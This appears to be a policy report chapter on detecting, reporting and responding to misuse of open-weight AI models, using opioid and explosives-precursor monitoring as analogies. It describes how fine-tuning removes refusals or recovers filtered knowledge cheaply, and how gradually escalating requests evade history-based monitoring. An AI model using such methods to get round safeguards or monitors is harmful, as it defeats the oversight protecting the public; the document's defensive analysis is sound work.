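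The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) listed several causes, including poor awareness along the supply chain, uneven enforcement and rules that differed between countries. A shop assistant who doesn't know that a cleaning product is on the list will not report the person buying ten bottles of it. The 2019 regulation was meant to fix these problems, but it is not yet clear whether it has. Officials were still evaluating it in November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

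In spring 2015, a report from staff at a German garden centre led police to a pipe bomb in a couple's home near Frankfurt. The staff had become suspicious of the couple, who had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide. The authorities cancelled a cycling race that was due to pass nearby. A court later convicted the man of weapons and forgery offences but could not establish that he had planned an attack.

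In late 2010, Norway's customs service gave the security police a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical seller. The list included Anders Breivik, but the security police had not followed up on his name by July 2011, when he killed 77 people.

### Painkillers for West Virginia

Since 1971, a federal rule has required American distributors of controlled medicines to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report them to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from the normal pattern.

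In December 2018 the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published an investigation of how distributors had applied this rule in West Virginia. One of its cases is a pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people. The distributor McKesson had set an initial limit of 8,000 hydrocodone pills a month for its customers. In 2007 it shipped this pharmacy an average of 9,650 a day, or about 290,000 a month, 36 times the limit. A simple check against the limit was enough to catch this, as long as someone acted on the result.

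Distributors had a financial reason not to report suspicious orders, because they earned nothing on the orders they reported. At Rochester Drug Cooperative, a distributor in New York State, oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016. Federal prosecutors said that the chief executive's pay more than doubled over the same period, to over $1.5 million. The company filled more than 1.5 million orders for controlled substances in those years and reported four as suspicious. Prosecutors counted at least 2,000 that it should have reported. A jury convicted the chief executive in 2022.

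Limits on individual pharmacies did not help much when distributors would raise them on request. House investigators found that distributors had raised limits without good reason or failed to enforce them. New York's attorney general alleged in 2019 that the largest distributors had warned pharmacies nearing their limits and helped some of them get around them. A limit stops detecting suspicious orders when the customer learns what it is and the sales department can raise it.

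Many of the reports distributors did file were of little use. Some companies sent the DEA a monthly list of large purchases after delivering the pills. The agency told them in 2007 that such lists did not meet the rule, because investigators need to hear about a suspicious order when the company discovers it. Walgreens, which supplied its own pharmacies, sent lists that ran to hundreds of pages, and paid $80 million in 2013 to settle claims about its record-keeping and reporting. McKesson, by contrast, reported only 16 of the more than 1.6 million orders it processed in Colorado between 2008 and 2013, and all 16 involved one customer it had recently dropped. It paid $150 million in 2017.

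The DEA did not make good use of its data either. Distributors must report every delivery of the main opioids to the agency, so it alone could see how many pills a pharmacy was getting from all its suppliers combined. It made little use of the database of these deliveries to look for problem pharmacies during the worst years. Each distributor saw only its own sales, and until 2018 the DEA did not let distributors see even how many other companies were supplying a customer. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others had reported to local offices, as the rule required, and nobody had combined the reports.

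### A limit that grows with the buyer

Many monitoring systems compare a buyer's orders with its own past orders. This accounts for differences in size between buyers, such as a hospital pharmacy and a village one, but a buyer can evade the check by increasing its orders gradually.

Suppose a pharmacy has ordered 1,000 pills a month for a long time and then orders 10% more each month than the month before. Its distributor flags any order that is more than twice the average of the previous twelve months.

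| Months of growth | Order | Average of the previous 12 months | Order divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1,772 | 1,143 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 3,138 | 1,782 | 1.76 |
| 24 | 9,850 | 5,593 | 1.76 |

The pharmacy's orders triple in a year and grow almost tenfold in two, yet no order ever exceeds 1.8 times the average. The average rises along with the orders. If orders grow by a fraction g each month, the ratio settles at

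12g / (1 − (1 + g)⁻¹²)

For g = 0.10, this is 1.76. To reach 2 and trigger the flag, the pharmacy's orders would have to grow by about 12.7% a month, quadrupling in a year. A distributor could lower the limit to 1.5 times the average, but would then flag many pharmacies that had one busy month.

It is better to compare the order with a fixed figure, such as the amount the buyer was ordering at the last review of its business. In the example, a limit of twice that amount would flag the order in the eighth month. Comparing the buyer with similar buyers also helps, but less where the whole area has a problem, because a pharmacy in southern West Virginia, for example, could look normal beside its neighbours.

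The European rule on explosives precursors has a mild form of the same weakness. A seller must verify a business customer at each sale of the more tightly restricted chemicals, unless it has verified that customer within the past year and the new order does not differ significantly from earlier ones. A customer that increases its orders gradually might therefore avoid another check for a year, after which the seller must verify it again.

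An inference host that judges each account only by its own history would make the same mistake as the distributors. A customer could begin with ordinary coding tasks and add a little more network scanning each week until most of its requests were preparations for break-ins. The host would do better to compare the account with similar accounts and with the purpose the customer gave at sign-up.

### What the courts made of it

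Masters Pharmaceutical, a drug distributor in Ohio, designed a reasonable system for detecting suspicious orders. A computer program compared each pharmacy's orders with those of the previous six months and held any that were unusually large, frequent or out of pattern. Employees were supposed to investigate the held orders, but they often reduced or deleted an order so that it no longer exceeded the program's limit, or released it after little or no inquiry. They rarely reported one. The DEA withdrew the company's registration, and a federal appeal court upheld the decision in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017). The court reasoned that any order the program held was suspicious, so the company had to report it and could not ship it unless an investigation removed the suspicion.

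The ruling makes it harder for a company to ignore orders that its own system flags, but it also gives the company a reason to flag fewer. In a December 2022 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that AmerisourceBergen, another large distributor, had deliberately changed its monitoring system to flag fewer orders for review.

Courts have found it harder to decide who should pay for the damage. The city of Huntington and the surrounding Cabell County, in West Virginia, sued the three largest distributors, which had delivered about 81 million opioid pills there in eight years, or roughly 100 a year for every resident. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the companies. He attributed the volume to doctors who had prescribed in good faith, and held that the state's law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community, did not extend to selling medicines. The appeal court asked West Virginia's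 highest court about this point in 2024, but the state court declined to answer in May 2025. In October 2025 the appeal court overturned the judgment and sent the case back to the trial judge. It held that nuisance law could apply and that he had misread the distributors' duties under federal drug law.

Ohio's supreme court had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2024, holding that a state statute barred such nuisance claims against pharmacies. Most other communities settled. The three distributors agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, with most of the money due long after the deliveries that the reports should have stopped.

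### When AI developers must report an incident

The new AI laws require reports of harm or events close to it, whereas the opioid rule required reports of orders. The three main laws apply only to developers of the largest models, so they leave out most companies that publish weights.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
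| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights, or after loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

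(The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.)

Suppose a developer covered by all three laws publishes a model's weights. A criminal group downloads the model, trains it further and runs it on its own server to break into a hospital's network. The hospital has to turn ambulances away, and a patient dies.

Under the EU rules, the death would be a serious incident, and the code would give the developer ten days to report it, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The hospital's records would not normally show which model the attackers used, or that they used one at all. Unless the police seize the server or one of the attackers talks, the developer will probably never learn that its model was involved, and so will never have to report the death.

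In California, the developer would probably not have to report the incident, even if it knew all the details. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the risk takes one of a few listed forms. A single death at a hospital is far below that threshold. The other reportable events fit open-weight models poorly. Theft of the weights matters little once anyone can download them, and a developer can detect a model deceiving it only on machines it monitors.

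New York's list of incidents follows California's, but its deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has happened. The shorter deadline could matter a great deal for a model that runs on the developer's servers. It would not change much for private copies, because the developer may never learn of an incident involving one, in which case neither state's deadline would start.

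All these deadlines depend on what developers know, which gives them a reason not to look. The EU comes closest to dealing with this. The AI Act requires developers to track serious incidents as well as report them, and the Code of Practice suggests ways to do this without access to users' requests. They include following police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and making it easy for users and companies that modify the model to report problems. This resembles a chemical seller's duty to have detection procedures, and an inspector could check it in the same way. The duty would be stronger if it set a minimum, such as reading certain sources each week and answering every outside report within a few days.

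### What a developer can still find out

A developer that also runs its published model on its own servers can study how people abuse that version. Tse and colleagues recommend using abuse of comparable hosted systems to infer how people misuse downloaded copies. If Z.ai noticed a new kind of fraud among users of its hosted GLM-5.3, it could reasonably expect people to use downloaded copies for the same fraud, and it could warn banks. Estimating how common the fraud was on those copies would be much harder, because skilled offenders are likely to avoid the hosted version.

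Users and researchers see problems that the developer cannot, but they need somewhere to report them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that even specialists were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. People also stay silent when reporting takes too long or they don't know they can do it.

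Police and security companies have produced some of the most specific findings. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software, emailed to government officials, that used a language model to write its commands while it ran. The team linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. The software sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosting service. Alibaba, which made the model, would not have seen the requests. The hosting service received them, but each one on its own probably looked like a routine question about Windows commands. Investigators could identify the model because its name was written in the software.

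A finding like this can also mislead. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-driven ransomware, which ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a local machine. The program was an experiment by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during testing. ESET had described the program correctly but could not have known its purpose from the code. If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours, it would have reported the university's experiment.

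Incident databases collect such cases. Rao and colleagues list three, run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and cite earlier research showing that each uses its own criteria. Participants in their workshops also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. A developer searching these databases for its own model will therefore find dramatic cases and those in which a journalist learned the model's name, but hardly ever a small fraud committed with an unnamed derivative.

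None of these sources is nearly as informative as a log of requests. They are better for discovering a new type of misuse than for measuring how common it is or finding the person responsible. Knowing the type may be enough for a developer deciding what to test before its next release.

### What governments have been watching

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI. They held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities, reviewed 87 papers, and used both to list what makes AI systems difficult to monitor in use. Most of the list concerns systems that someone controls, such as a company's chatbot. They quote a participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and they cite research on how much effort it takes to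 review downstream use without a central body to do it.

Several of their other findings apply especially to open models. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is a trade secret. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share. No agreed guidance exists on how to report an incident or how to handle a report once it arrives. These are the views of people who chose to attend or publish, so they don't show how common each problem is. NIST also limited the study to AI systems themselves and left out how models spread, which matters most once weights are public.

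Another American agency had proposed to fill that gap two years earlier. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications policy. In 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* on open models advised against restricting weights for the time being, because there was too little evidence either way, and called on the government to monitor the risks instead. For each risk, officials would choose

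1. one or more early indicators, technical or social;
2. a threshold for each indicator;
3. the measures they would consider if the indicator crossed it.

One indicator was the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway" because it is the time officials have to act before open models catch up. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and recommended building it.

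Parts of the plan have come about under other names. The executive order that had commissioned the report was revoked in January 2025, but CAISI now tests leading open models, including Chinese ones, and AISI in Britain measures the runway for hacking. These are good indicators, but the rest of the plan seems to be missing. The American government has not published any thresholds or said what it would do if a model crossed one, and its own review exempts American open-weight models. So officials may learn that the runway has shrunk without having decided how to respond. The DEA had a similar problem with its delivery records. It had the numbers but no rule for how many pills sent to one small town should trigger an inspection.

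### What belongs in a report

The opioid cases suggest that a report should describe one event, arrive while someone can still act on it, and give the recipient enough to start work. For an open-weight model, it would ideally contain

- what happened, when and to whom, and whether it is still going on;
- which model was involved, with the version and a hash of the file if there is one;
- how the reporter identified the model, and how sure they are;
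- where it ran, whether at a named host, on a rented processor or on a private machine;
- whether it was a derivative, and where others can download it;
- what the reporter has already done, such as suspending an account or saving logs;
- who else knows.

How the reporter identified the model usually gets too little attention. A model name found inside a malicious program is strong evidence. If investigators have seized the model file, comparing its weights with those of published models gives even stronger evidence. A watermark in 200 words of text is much weaker, and a victim's impression that an email "sounded like AI" doesn't identify any model. If reports don't distinguish these kinds of evidence, an incident database will fill up with unsupported attributions to whichever model is best known.

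A report should leave out information the recipient doesn't need. A host that reports a customer for preparing a break-in may have to include some of the customer's requests, but not a year of unrelated conversations.

The other danger is sending too many reports. Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day, which would be 10 billion requests, assuming 4,000 tokens per request. A program that wrongly flagged one request in a million would still produce 10,000 false alarms a day, and a host that forwarded them all would be sending the equivalent of Walgreens' monthly lists. A person has to review the flagged accounts before anyone calls the police. Counting accounts makes more sense than counting requests, because one customer's campaign can set off hundreds of flags.

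### Who should receive it

Different organizations can act on different parts of a report. The police can arrest someone, a host can close an account, a model hub can take down a derivative model, and the developer can change its next model. A government testing body such as CAISI or AISI can check whether the model has the reported ability and whether other models have it too. A hospital that has just suffered an attack will not work out which of these to contact.

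Europe's system for reporting suspicious sales of explosives precursors is again a useful but flawed example. A shopkeeper needs only one telephone number, but the right number depends on where the sale took place. Germany alone lists sixteen contact points, one for each state's police. This works for chemicals because they have a physical location, but misuse of an AI model may involve a developer in Beijing, a host in Virginia, an attacker in a third country and a victim in a fourth. A single national desk that accepts every report and forwards it to those who can act, at home and abroad, would suit AI better. It should also keep a copy of every report in one place, to avoid the DEA's mistake of leaving them in local offices.

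The desk should also report back to the companies that send it reports. A host told that three other companies have flagged the same payment card can act at once, and is more likely to file the next report. For years, opioid distributors judged each pharmacy only by their own sales to it, while the DEA held the total across all distributors.

### Protecting people who report

A company that reports a customer risks being sued by that customer, and if it reports its own model's part in a crime, the victims' lawyers could use the report as evidence against it. American law has addressed the first risk for banks for decades by shielding them from liability to customers for reporting suspicious transactions. It also forbids them to tell the customer about the report. AI hosts would need similar rules, and privacy law would need to state clearly what they may pass on. The protection should cover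 honest mistakes but not invented accusations, because an innocent customer could lose an account or have police come to their home after a false report.

Protecting companies when they report suspicious use won't be enough if they also face heavy penalties for every case they miss, because the safest course would then be to report everything. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators can read closely. The EU takes a more sensible approach to marketplaces, judging them on whether they had reasonable procedures and not on each transaction that got past them.

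California addresses the second risk in part by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. It also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other employees with the same evidence would have to rely on general employment law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors and former staff.

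Outside researchers have the least legal protection, although they are often the only people looking for misuse of open-weight models. Downloading a public model and testing it is usually lawful. Probing a suspicious service that runs a derivative may breach its terms or a computer-misuse law, and the operator has an incentive to threaten a lawsuit. Lawmakers could protect researchers who test in good faith, take no more data than they need, and send their findings to the national desk before publishing them. Software companies have long promised similar protection to people who find flaws in their products. The operator of a derivative built for fraud would not make such a promise, so the law would have to protect these researchers.

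## Responding when misuse is found

Once a report reaches someone who can act on it, there are about six things to try. None of them deletes the copies of a model that people already have. The times in the table are rough and assume everyone acts promptly.

| Response | Who can do it | Time needed | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn likely targets | Developer, police, government testing bodies | Hours | The misuser's ability to carry on |
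| Remove the model from hubs | The hub or the uploader | Hours to days | Earlier downloads and copies on other sites |
| Cut off hosted access | Inference hosts | Hours to days | Use on private machines and at other hosts |
| Publish a safer replacement | Developer | Weeks to months | Use of the old version by anyone who prefers it |
| Pursue the user | Police, prosecutors, victims with a lawyer | Months to years | The harm already done, and misuse by others |
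| Strengthen defences outside the model | Software makers, banks, laboratories, governments | Months to years | Harm done in the meantime |

A bank warned about a new kind of fraud can start watching for it the same day. But the sender of a warning has to know who is at risk, and often nobody does. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people that users of the message board 4chan posted over 41 days in early 2026, and estimated that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. The program used to separate the two groups was right 88% of the time in a small test, so the figure is approximate, but thousands of these items probably show private individuals whom no stranger could find and warn.

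### A removal after seven days

OpenAI could undo its 2025 update of GPT-4o because it ran every copy, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. At that rate, if someone found a dangerous fault on the day of release and the hub removed the model a week later, people would already have downloaded about 700,000 copies.

Because of repeat and automated downloads, far fewer than 700,000 people would have a copy, but any one of them could upload the model again. Removal mainly affects people who haven't downloaded the model yet and won't look far for it.

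### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022). The organisation behind the dataset took it down at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. This did not change models already trained on the old version, and David Thiel, who wrote the report, wanted developers to withdraw those too.

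The company Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that it no longer maintained. Removing a page takes minutes, but Runway did it eight months after the Stanford report and almost two years after the model's release.

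Copies soon replaced Runway's original. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file with the same hash as Runway's, so the two are identical. Comfy-Org says people need the old model to test software. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another copy as a mirror of the deprecated page. A third page on Hugging Face, with no description, showed 9,410 downloads in a month for what appears to be the same model.

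Such a file is very easy for a hub to block, because the hub only has to compare hashes. But Runway had announced a routine retirement, and the model's licence allowed redistribution, so Hugging Face had no statement from the developer that the model was dangerous and no licence breach to act on. A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons should say so and give hubs the hashes.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people used version 1.5 less afterwards. Cui and colleagues attribute a little over 42% of the abusive images in their sample to the Stable Diffusion family, but that figure includes later versions, and the attributions are only a commercial detector's best estimates.

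### Fifty thousand deleted models

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. The site deleted at least 50,000 of these models, but it gave uploaders brief notice first, and volunteers had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how archivists uploaded the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity would find nothing. A separate website let visitors enter a model's old name, address or hash and sent them to the new copy. The reporter traced about 5,000 models this way, roughly a tenth of those deleted. More must survive on private disks and in places the website did not index. But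 one archivist told 404 Media that the group could not back up "many thousands" of models, so the ban probably did reduce the public supply.

Hugging Face could have used the same hashes as the reporter. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied the largest archive of this kind, CivArchive, which mostly links to copies stored elsewhere. They traced 3,820 archived files to 942 Hugging Face pages uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of those pages had no description or an empty one, so a moderator reading descriptions would miss them. Comparing hashes would catch every exact copy, and Wang and colleagues want hubs to share the hashes of models they remove. This would work until uploaders started altering the files slightly. Hubs would then have to compare the weights directly.

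*Monet* also found 997 models still reachable through CivArchive after Civitai had removed them, or 12% of the archive's models in the study. The study covers image models advertised for anything that the big hubs' rules restrict, from sexual images to copyrighted cartoon characters. It did not count removed models that had disappeared altogether, so the 12% is not the share of removed models that remain available.

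An earlier rule change at Civitai, on 23 April 2025, had little visible effect on new uploads. The site gained 451 new models of this broad kind in April and 446 in May. On 24 April, CivArchive added a very large number of models from Civitai. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, although a single bulk import by the archive would look the same.

Some users seem to have moved to 4chan. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted there from June to November 2025 and found that mentions of models and related tools rose briefly in July and August. The data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison. In July one user complained that people now had to make their own celebrity models and that models of two particular women were missing. This is only one comment, but it is consistent with the ban having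 made abuse more laborious without preventing it.

No one has published figures comparing the number of abusive images made before and after the ban. Cui and colleagues' count shows that people were still making a great many the following winter. Most of those images showed people who were not famous, and newer tools can work from a single photograph, so removing models of actresses from Civitai makes little difference to these victims.

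### Hosts, courts and outside defences

Hosted services are easier to change. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of their models offered through two commercial services, all but two of them through Runware. If Runware dropped them, its customers would need another host or their own equipment. Neither service publishes usage figures, so the number of people affected is unknown.

A developer can also use its terms to put pressure on hosts. In July 2025 Stability AI, which develops most versions of Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator on 30 July, the day before the new policy took effect. People running the models on their own computers could continue as before.

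A company that hosts a model can move all its customers to a safer version at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a correction to published weights reaches only those who choose to install it.

Whether a user can be prosecuted depends heavily on where they live. In England and Wales, creating or sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence. American federal law covers sharing but not creation, according to Mai and colleagues, and state laws vary. Minnesota bans services that let users undress people in photographs, but exempts those that require real technical skill from the user, an exemption that may cover much of what people do with open-weight models. Investigators also need evidence. If police seize a computer and find an image with a model's watermark, the watermark can help them show that the owner made the image rather than downloaded it.

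Pursuing a few people might still have a wide effect. The most prolific producer in Cui and colleagues' sample made 780 items, about 3% of the total. Medeiros and colleagues followed 71 named users who moved from other activity to posting abusive images, and 40 of them had earlier had contact with someone who taught the methods. People who already meant to make such images would naturally seek out teachers, so the teaching may not have caused the change. More than 95% of posts on the forum were anonymous.

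The slowest response is to make the target harder to harm. Once a company has repaired a software flaw, no model can exploit it, including models not yet published. Tse and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which could check each sequence before shipping it. This kind of defence suits hacking and biology much better than sexual abuse, because a photograph can't be repaired the way software can.

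### Fertiliser that is harder to turn into a bomb

Chemical suppliers who cannot monitor how buyers use a product have sometimes changed the product itself. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that terrorists have used in large bombs. Manufacturers can dilute it with ground limestone, which leaves a good fertiliser that is harder to turn into an explosive. Britain restricted the concentrated form in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s, and farmers in much of Europe now use the diluted one.

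Bombers adapted to controls on fertiliser. The IRA learned to use diluted fertiliser and was still setting off very large fertiliser bombs in the 1990s. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but insurgents kept making many of their bombs from diluted fertiliser smuggled in from Pakistan. As controls on the diluted fertiliser tightened, some switched to a chemical used to make matches.

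The National Research Council's 1998 study of illegal bombings found no practical additive that would make the fertiliser reliably safe. One from the 1960s had seemed promising until later tests detonated fertiliser treated with it. Dilution does make bombers do more work, which takes time and space and so gives others a chance to notice them. Nobody knows how many have given up as a result, because abandoned attempts leave no record.

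This protection means farmers have to haul and spread about a quarter more fertiliser to feed the same field, because the diluted kind is about 27% nitrogen and the concentrated kind about 34%. The EU also restricts who can buy ammonium nitrate. Its rules on explosives precursors bar the general public, but not farmers, from buying it above a fairly low strength, and the limit is low enough to cover the usual diluted fertiliser.

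Reformulating a product can also lead people to switch to something worse. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced the pill with one that was harder to crush. Misuse fell, but heroin deaths then rose fastest in the US states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

The closest equivalent for AI is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Filtering leaves much less of that knowledge to recover than refusal training, which can be undone because the knowledge is still in the weights.

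In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying how they filtered the data for material related to biological weapons. A fast program first picked out documents containing certain terms. A small language model then checked many of these to determine which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

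The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

This result is much stronger than the one for refusals, which a few dozen examples can undo, but the attack still takes little computing. By the earlier estimate for training, 300 million tokens on a model of this size take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a day and a half on a processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, put the cost of such attacks at tens of dollars. Collecting the text, which would fill more than 2,000 long books, may be harder. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would hold a misuser back.

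Users can also get around the filter without training the model. When the researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or paper containing the answer, it could answer questions about biological threats. Anyone running the model privately can connect it to a search engine. A model that lacks knowledge of a field may search it badly, as a layperson would, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. One existing safeguard stopped the filtered model from using supplied documents, until further training removed that safeguard.

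Results from other studies are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and a test on gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. Developers rarely say how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. The effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little about simple tendencies such as abusive language, or about narrower scientific topics.

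Image models fit this pattern. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for versions of Stable Diffusion after 1.5 to keep out child abuse material, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Yet of the models in *Monet* that named their base, about 57% came from two families, Illustrious and Pony, which other developers had built on one of those later versions, Stable Diffusion XL. This shows how readily people add what a base model lacks. It does not show that the filter failed at its purpose, because most models in the study involved adult sexual content or copyrighted characters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, note that people make add-ons to a base model from their own small collections of pictures, so cleaning the original dataset has little effect on them. About 20 photographs are enough to train a model to reproduce one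 person's face.

Hacking may be the hardest misuse to prevent by filtering training data, because a model learns to find and repair flaws from much the same code and security reports. Removing all of this material would make the model safer but also a poor programmer, and programming is a large part of what people want these models for. Even in biology, the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A commercial developer would also have to filter text in dozens of languages, and may not discover a mistake until an expensive training run is over.

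### Changing the next release

Suppose that police find a criminal group using a retrained copy of GLM-5.3 to break into hospitals. Z.ai cannot alter that copy. It should first test whether the published model can carry out the attack after similar retraining, and whether older open models can too. If a model from the previous year does just as well, a safer successor to GLM-5.3 will make little difference to this crime, and it would be better to work on securing the hospitals' software.

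If the ability is new, developers should include the attack in their tests of the next model, and testers should run it on a version without safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat tests after any material change to a model, and a discovered crime is at least as good a reason to repeat them. The crime may also justify holding back the next model's weights until hospitals have installed the necessary fixes, since developers can still stage the release of a model that nobody has downloaded.

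Filtering takes longer to apply. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2, so what Z.ai learned about GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 could have changed only the training that came after the base. A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in its base model can't filter it out until it trains the next base, and may publish several more models before then.

The old model will also compete with the new one. Comfy-Org still offers Stable Diffusion 1.5 even though, by its own account, the model is several generations out of date. Most people will move to a filtered model if it does their ordinary work better, and hosts will then have less reason to keep offering the old one. If the filtered model is noticeably worse, even users with no bad intentions will keep using the old one.
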